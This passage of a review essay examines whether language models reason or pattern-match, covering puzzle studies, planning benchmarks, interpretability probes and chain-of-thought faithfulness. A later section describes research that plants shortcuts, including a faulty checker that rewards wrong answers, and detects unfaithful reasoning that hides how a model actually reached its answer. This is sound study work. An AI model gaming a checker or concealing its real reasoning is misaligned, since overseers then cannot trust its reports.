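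Giving the models a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them. They reported the same result for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they provided for that puzzle was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and undoes those that lead nowhere. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, so this result is weaker evidence that models have trouble carrying out known steps.

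One comparison between puzzles bears directly on the surface-feature explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data. The puzzles also differ in that the Tower of Hanoi has a simple routine that always works, while River Crossing with a small boat requires some search.

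### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Some of the River Crossing puzzles in the first version of the study had no solution. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues left these puzzles out of a revised version, but replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

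Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so the failure at that size was specific to certain models. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes 197 crossings, but they follow an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which take far fewer crossings but leave few safe choices. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a planning problem is for a model.

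Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks some 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. But accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the answer is still well within the limit. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped early to limit the length of their answers. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This could explain why the chains of thought became shorter, but not why models made illegal moves. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

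Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking for only a few moves at a time and restarting from the position reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal. The length of a single answer therefore can't fully explain these failures.

Output limits cause failures in some planning tests. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 PDDL problems from five domains. Two versions of Gemini 2 Flash sometimes returned no plan because they reached their output limit. The best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems.

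Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models could evidently produce the algorithm, but they may have recalled it from training, since it is a textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools for the same reason. Standard programs for their puzzles are probably in the training data, so running one would not show whether a model can work through the steps itself. This argument is fair for these four puzzles but weaker for a new problem, where the model would first have to work out what program to write.

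### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, makes its errors independently and never corrects them. Its chance of completing *T* steps is then *p*ᵀ. At 99% accuracy per step, that is the 37% chance over 100 steps mentioned earlier, while 99.9% accuracy gives about 90%. Each additional disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of success falls very quickly:

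| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A sudden collapse is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a general method. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assumed that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and pattern matching would collapse abruptly. But they also give the formula above, which implies that a sound method with rare errors would collapse abruptly too.

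Their paper is still useful as a retest with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It covers nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. The strongest models failed at harder levels than the others did, and GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all its tests. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Nearly every model failed even the easiest level of Sudoku. Formatting errors counted as failures, so some of the Sudoku failures may have come from having to give the answer as a string of 81 characters.

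*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates execution errors from planning errors by using a task that needs no plan. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it gets another word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but by the 15th turn fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that many failures on long problems are failures of execution, and that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If *p* is the accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

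However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results well. If half of Claude's attempts at ten disks had gone wrong by move 100, its accuracy per move would be about 99.3%. At that rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 80% of the time, but it actually did so nearly every time. Errors per move seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows.

Sinha and colleagues found one reason for this. When they planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later on. Larger models had the same problem, but recent reasoning models did not, so the effect is unlikely to explain the collapse of reasoning models.

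Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that also covers reasoning models. A transformer's attention mechanism should pick out the few tokens that matter at each step, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this noise builds up with the length *c* of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the noise passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

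accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The formula thus produces the pattern in Apple's results, where scores are nearly perfect and then fall steeply.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In their Tower of Hanoi task, they shuffled the disks' labels and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. The fit is good evidence that accuracy depends on length in a regular way, but weaker evidence for noise in the attention mechanism, which they did not measure. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, then worked once the prompt prescribed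 a procedure. They suspect the model had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers.

Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of the compounding-error argument. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a longer answer gives them more chances to pick a bad one. The researchers removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Random choice is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model can also miscalculate without randomness, and those errors still accumulate.

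### Random slips and hard steps

If errors are random, asking several times and taking the most common answer should remove most of them. A model that is right 90% of the time will have a correct majority in 97% of groups of three independent answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Each call to the model covers one move, and the system chooses that move by a vote among several answers. It made over a million moves without a mistake. Each move is evidently easy for a model, and the difficulty comes from making so many in a row. The program around the model keeps the steps in order, as it did when BART solved logic problems one step at a time.

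Voting works less well in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and measured the error rate at each step. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors at most 8% of the time at any step. In Checker Jumping, nearly all steps had almost no errors, but on large boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. If a model is right only 40% of the time at a step and always makes the same mistake, a majority of three votes is right just 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

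Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so the puzzle itself doesn't make these steps hard. Asking a model to write the next eight steps instead of one made it more accurate at its worst steps, perhaps because a bad move leads to visible problems soon afterwards. Surface features could be involved if a board position resembles others in which a different move is right and the model responds to the resemblance. But Pushkin and Abbé did not look for such a feature, and they show only that the errors are systematic.

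### Computation in one pass, and search

As with the logic problems, a transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in one pass, and writing out steps lets it compute more. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle even four additions in a single turn without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled over 2,100.

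This limit is a strong explanation for the failures of models that answer directly. It may also contribute to failures when a reasoning model writes too little, as the models Apple tested did on large puzzles. But it doesn't explain why a model that writes out every move of the Tower of Hanoi makes an illegal one, since each move takes very little calculation.

Other planning problems have no simple routine. A solver must try an action, remember which states it has visited, and go back when it reaches a dead end. If models are bad at this kind of systematic search, they should do well where a routine exists and badly where it doesn't, whatever the number of steps. Gemini's results on River Crossing fit this prediction. The results that Corrêa and colleagues report for problems with ordinary names fit it partly:

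| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro (of 45) | Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 23 |
| Miconic | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |

The model solved far more problems than the planner in Spanner and Childsnack, which have repetitive patterns of actions. It solved fewer in Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can make the puzzle unsolvable. Miconic fits this contrast less well. Its task, carrying passengers in an elevator, also has an obvious routine, but the model missed nine problems that the planner solved, possibly because the plans were long.

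The longest valid plan in the study, a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5, is also from Miconic. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of producing it would be about one in 35 million. To succeed half the time, a model would need 99.96% accuracy per step, or some way of correcting its errors before answering. The plan rules out any low fixed limit on the number of steps a language model can carry out. It is weaker evidence about search, because a long plan in Miconic may repeat the same few actions for each passenger.

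### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change a problem. In the table, "another distribution" means problems of the same size and difficulty that come from a different source.

| Explanation | Renamed | Enlarged | Another distribution | Attempted with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical features | No drop if the features are counts | A drop where the features no longer predict the answer, even if few steps are needed | A drop | A gain only if the model hands the problem over correctly |
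| Compounding errors | Little change, apart from copying errors | A drop that depends on the number of steps | No drop | A large gain |
| Output limits | No drop unless the new names use more tokens | Failure once the answer no longer fits | No drop | A large gain, since a program is short |
| Lack of systematic search | No drop | A drop where there are many dead ends, little where a routine works | No drop | A large gain from a planning program |
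| Fixed depth | No drop | A drop when the model answers directly, much less when it writes steps | No drop | A large gain |

In their simple forms, none of these explanations predicts the large drops that many models showed on renamed problems. Explaining them requires a further assumption, such as approximate retrieval or reliance on the everyday meanings of words.

Enlarging a problem is a weak test of the surface-feature explanation because the rival explanations also predict some kind of drop in performance. Letting the model use tools does not separate the explanations well either. If a model succeeds with a planning program, it can describe the problem correctly, but its earlier failure without the program could have come from slips, a lack of room or poor search.

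Changing the distribution is the most informative test, since only the explanation in the first row predicts a drop in performance. The LP-trained BERT failed on a third of the RP problems that needed a single inference, where neither compounding errors nor depth could be the cause. The 15-puzzle model's failure on nearly solved boards also counts against any explanation based on length alone. Both models were small and trained on a single task.

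### Judging actions and judging what is reachable

ACPBench-Hard is a set of 1,040 questions that divides planning into eight tasks. Some tasks are about single actions, such as identifying which actions are possible now or which facts an action changes. Others are about everything that could happen later, such as finding a fact that can never become true, or a landmark, which is a fact that must become true at some point in every valid plan.

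Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the questions to 11 open models with up to 27 billion weights. They then compared statistical models of the results. In the one they preferred, each language model has two separate abilities, and its chance of answering a question correctly is

*P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the difficulties of the question, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90% chance on the first part and 20% on the second has an 18% chance overall.

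The first ability mattered most for judging which actions are possible, what they change and whether a plan is valid. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second mattered most for judging what is reachable and finding landmarks, and it hardly improved with either. The division into exactly two abilities is uncertain, because the analysis used only 11 models and adding the second ability raised the share of held-out answers predicted correctly only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The difference in how the tasks responded to size and longer reasoning is the more important finding.

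The limit on computation in one pass can't explain this pattern by itself, because writing more steps should then have helped with both kinds of question. A lack of systematic search explains it better. A model can check whether an action is possible by comparing a few preconditions with the current state, but to show that a fact can never become true, it has to rule out every sequence of actions that could make it true.

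Huang and colleagues also gave the models files in which to record the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends. In seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, overall accuracy was no better than with an ordinary chain of thought. Storage is evidently not enough if the model searches badly. A long search also gives the model more chances to make mistakes, so compounding errors may be part of the problem.

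Surface features might also contribute, for example if models call a fact reachable because it resembles facts that usually are. The study did not test this by varying such features separately from the answers, and it did not include the strongest models. The long valid plans by GPT-5 and Gemini show that larger models can reach many goals, but finding a plan is a different task from proving that none exists.

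### How the explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible. In the formula for compounding errors, the accuracy of each step can vary, so that the chance of success becomes

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T.

Surface features could affect the accuracy of individual steps. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate in familiar situations and 95% accurate in unfamiliar ones, where a misleading resemblance sometimes leads it to the wrong action. It would complete 100 familiar steps 90% of the time. If ten of those steps were unfamiliar, it would succeed only 55% of the time. Both plans have 100 steps, so recording only plan length would not show why the success rate fell.

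A limit on how much a model can compute in one pass can also make the model more likely to use shortcuts. That may be why BERT seemed to rely on statistical features in the deeper logic problems, even though it had enough layers in principle to solve them.

Search and output limits interact similarly, because a model that explores many dead ends can run out of tokens even when the final plan is short. A good rule of thumb for choosing actions would reduce the search, and statistical features may supply one. Classical planners also use estimates to decide which states to explore first. These estimates don't make a plan invalid as long as the planner checks every action, but a model that follows its estimate without checking may write an impossible plan.

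## What models' internals and written reasoning show

Accuracy alone can't show how a model reached an answer. A model that works through every inference and one that combines many rules of thumb may get the same test problems right and the same ones wrong. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers inside a model while it works, or test how the steps it writes relate to its final answer.

### Probing and causal intervention

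Each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Probing tests what information these activations contain. A researcher records them for many problems and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each problem from them. If the probe also succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that property in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. For example, a probe might predict the number of rules in a problem from the activations even if that number doesn't affect the model's answer.

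Causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher changes some activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as expected. In a common version, activation patching, the replacement activations come from another problem. For example, the researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and stores its activations, then runs it on "226 − 68 =" and swaps in the stored activations for one component. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component helps to produce the answer.

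### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used both methods to study how four language models do simple arithmetic without writing any steps. In Llama 3 8B, patching found a part of the network that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Probes could read the answer accurately only in the second half of the network's 32 layers. A neuron here is a single number in a feed-forward layer, and about 200 neurons per layer in that half, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers.

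Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. They found evidence that this was the main mechanism even early in training.

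Several partial rules can determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose four neurons each favour the numbers that meet one condition on the result of 226 − 68:

| Condition | Numbers that still fit |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 |
| Even | 16 |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168 and 178 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

None of these conditions requires the full subtraction. The result must be even, for example, because both numbers are.

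The rule that an even number minus an even number is even holds wherever the problem comes from, so it never points to a wrong answer. In a SimpleLogic problem, a long list of rules only makes "true" more likely, by an amount that depends on the sampling method. Partial rules in arithmetic can therefore work out of distribution in a way that a correlation can't. Real neurons are less exact than this example, because the researchers counted a match when a neuron's behaviour overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%.

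The larger weakness is that these neurons cover only a limited range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers that the models read as single tokens, which for Llama 3 8B means numbers up to 1,000. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 does not help a model add two 20-digit numbers, whereas the school method of carrying digits works at any length.

### A search procedure with a fallback

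In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues found something much closer to a general procedure. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. For each tree, the model received the edges in random order, the root, and a goal at the end of one branch, and had to write the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

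The model worked backwards from the goal. Its first layer labeled each node with the identity of the node above it in the tree. A probe for this information scored 0.11 out of 1 before that layer and 1.00 after it. Each of the other five layers could then move up one level.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of a layer's attention mechanism with its output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the level the layer was supposed to have reached. If the layer only passes that node on, the swap should make no difference. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

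When the goal was further away, the model traced several parts of the tree at once and joined them. If that wasn't enough, it fell back on a rule of thumb, checking whether the nodes directly below its current position were the ends of branches. The end of a branch is a dead end unless it is the goal, so the check can rule out a wrong move, but the model has to guess if both branches continue.

One small network thus contained both a procedure and a heuristic, and used the heuristic when the procedure needed more layers than the network had. BERT's scores on logic problems suggested a similar division, with a few sound steps of inference followed by something less reliable, but in Brinkmann and colleagues' model the division is visible in the network itself. The tree task resembles the path-star task, but random trees place the goal at many distances, so the model could probably learn short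 paths first, much as in Frydenlund's modified versions of the path-star task.

Theoretical results suggest that ordinary training can find such procedures. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees it did not see in training if it writes out intermediate steps.

Limited depth can also make a model sensitive to surface details, such as the order in which a problem states its facts. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer solved every problem that needed three steps, 46.1% of those that needed four and 25.1% of those that needed five. The paper's theory predicts that success at four steps depends on the order of the facts. That order doesn't affect the correct answer, and it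 need not have correlated with the answer in training. A drop in accuracy after the facts are reordered may therefore result from limited depth rather than from reliance on statistical features.

### Symbolic structure in larger models

The best evidence of structure inside a larger model comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four researchers, Tom McCoy and Tal Linzen, had earlier helped build HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts in language inference.

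They asked how a network keeps track of which element is in which position. If it simply added up the numbers for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the total would be the same for "dogs chase cats". Their hypothesis is that networks combine each element with its position before adding, so that the activations *E* for a whole sentence or formula are approximately

*E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*.

Here *f*ᵢ is a list of numbers representing an element, such as "cats", and *r*ᵢ is one representing its position, such as the subject of the sentence. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. *W* and *b* convert the total into the network's format.

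McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of transforming English sentences. They then replaced the model's activations for each problem with the formula's output. With the best set of positions, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. A version that recorded which words were present but not their positions did worse.

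The formula also lets researchers edit activations precisely. To turn the activations for the list Q, M, Z into those for Q, M, U, they subtract the part for "Z in third place" and add the part for "U in third place". They used the same method to change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which changes the correct answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. When they moved the word "polite" from the tourists in a sentence to the economists, the model nearly always responded as if the sentence had called the economists polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

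These results show that GPT-OSS represents how a problem's parts are arranged and uses that arrangement to produce answers. A model that relied only on counts would not respond correctly when the same word moved to another position. But the researchers did not study what the model then does with the arrangement. A bag of heuristics could take well-organised information as input, so the findings are compatible with those of Nikankin and colleagues. Representing the structure is also not enough to solve a problem. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the syllogisms correctly, although the formula fitted its activations there too.

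The tasks were short and followed fixed formats, and the researchers had to propose the possible positions themselves. They also tested whether the formula could predict activations for elements in positions that were not used to fit it. For GPT-OSS, it did clearly better than a strong guessing strategy on every task except arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics for arithmetic in other models, but nobody has shown that the two findings have the same cause.

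### Skipped steps in written reasoning

A chain of thought seems to offer an easier view of the process than activations do. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it has written. They trained small transformers on two million calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. After writing the middle step, the model can calculate the answer from that step, or ignore it and work from the original expression. If the training examples contain no errors, both methods produce the same text.

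To test whether models used the written middle step, Wang and colleagues replaced the 18 in it with a random number and checked whether the answer changed. Models trained on clean data did use the step. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, which is supposed to push models towards shortcuts. Working from the middle step takes one operation and working from the original expression takes two, so here the bias favoured step-by-step work.

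Errors in the training data reversed this. In one experiment, about 10% of the middle steps were wrong, compared with 1% of the original expressions. The model first relied on the middle step and gave about 90% of the expected answers. With more training, it still wrote the middle step but relied mainly on the original expression, and it gave about 99% of the expected answers.

Wang and colleagues then added a shortcut, using problems of the form (*a* − *b*) × *c* or (*a* + *b*) × *c*, calculated modulo 38. They treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of *c* because the answer is then often 0. They report that models skipped the middle step more often on problems with these values than on problems in general.

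This result is weaker than it looks. Multiplying by 0 always gives 0, and multiplying by 19 gives 0 half the time, but multiplying by 2 gives 0 in only 2 cases out of 38. More importantly, if *c* is 0, a random change to the middle step can't change the right answer, so even a model that followed every step would seem to ignore that step. Such a model would keep the same answer after about 52% of the random changes on the shortcut problems and about 8% on problems in general. A gap between the two groups is therefore expected even if the model skips no steps. The other measures in the study have the same weakness, but the experiment with errors in the training data does not, because there a different middle number always requires a different answer.

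### Early commitment to an answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for shortcuts in the timing of a model's decision. Their method, ConfLens, cuts a chain of thought off after each step and measures how far the model has already settled on an answer. The measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible continuations at the point where the answer begins. Four equally likely continuations give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Low entropy early in the chain suggests that the model chose its answer before doing the work.

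The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. Some prompts gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. The researchers also trained models on problems with the answer hidden in the prompt, for example as the question's index number. Finally, they trained models with a faulty checker, which in mathematics accepted any number divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or faulty checker but failed without it.

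The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. A method scores high only if it finds most of the shortcuts and raises few false alarms. TRACE is an earlier method that relies on repeated sampling.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the text | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
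| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens did about as well as TRACE or better, and took roughly a tenth of the time or less. Both usually did much better than GPT-4o, which was given only the written reasoning. The professor's hint was the hardest shortcut to detect. On code, the three methods were nearly equal.

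A model may also become confident early because it can solve the problem in one pass, so early confidence doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. The researchers reduced this risk in mathematics by choosing difficult questions. They also planted the shortcuts, and their hints contained the complete answer. A feature like the number of rules only changes how likely each answer is, and it is unclear whether a model's use of it would be as easy to detect.

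### Why written steps are weak evidence

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that two different processes can produce the same text. The text can omit whatever led to the answer, as it often did in the tests of ConfLens. Gemini, for instance, may have used its familiarity with a renamed planning domain without naming the domain. The text can also contain errors that had no effect on the answer. In an earlier example, most of PaLM's correct answers to logic problems came with faulty proofs.

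Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when it can't reach that answer without them, as with long runs of additions in the running-total task. The answer must then depend on some of the text, though it is still unclear which parts. Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes to match is a more reliable test than reading the steps, provided the change should affect the answer.

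### Whether many heuristics amount to reasoning

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. By this definition, Brinkmann and colleagues' model reasons when it traces a short path, because each layer builds on the result of the one before. Llama 3 8B mostly doesn't reason when it subtracts, because many neurons contribute to the answer in parallel. Some of those neurons prepare information for later layers, so the distinction isn't absolute.

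The arithmetic findings may support the view that models only imitate reasoning. If so, a large enough collection of heuristics looks like a rule until a problem falls outside its coverage. Similarly, the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study which found that language models extend word patterns by analogy, not by strict grammatical rules. That study concerns language rather than logic or planning, and because it likens the models to people, it is hard to use as an argument against them.

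McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that networks come close to symbolic systems without matching them exactly. They cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits, which a true symbolic system would have exceeded. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that McCoy compared this to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but shows a pattern from further away. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) adds that language tends to reflect the relational structure of the thoughts it communicates. If so, a model that matches patterns in text may pick up some of that structure.

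Heuristics and procedures can also work at different levels of the same task. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper recalls the product of each pair of digits and follows a procedure to combine them. A language model could use a bag of heuristics for each small calculation and a chain of thought to connect the results. Practice with written steps may also improve the internal process, since it made Vompa and Tammet's models more accurate when they answered directly.

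Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that current methods can settle such questions. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, and discusses the horse Clever Hans as a warning. Investigators discovered that the horse relied on cues only when they changed who asked the questions and what the horse could see, and more questions of the same kind would never have revealed this.
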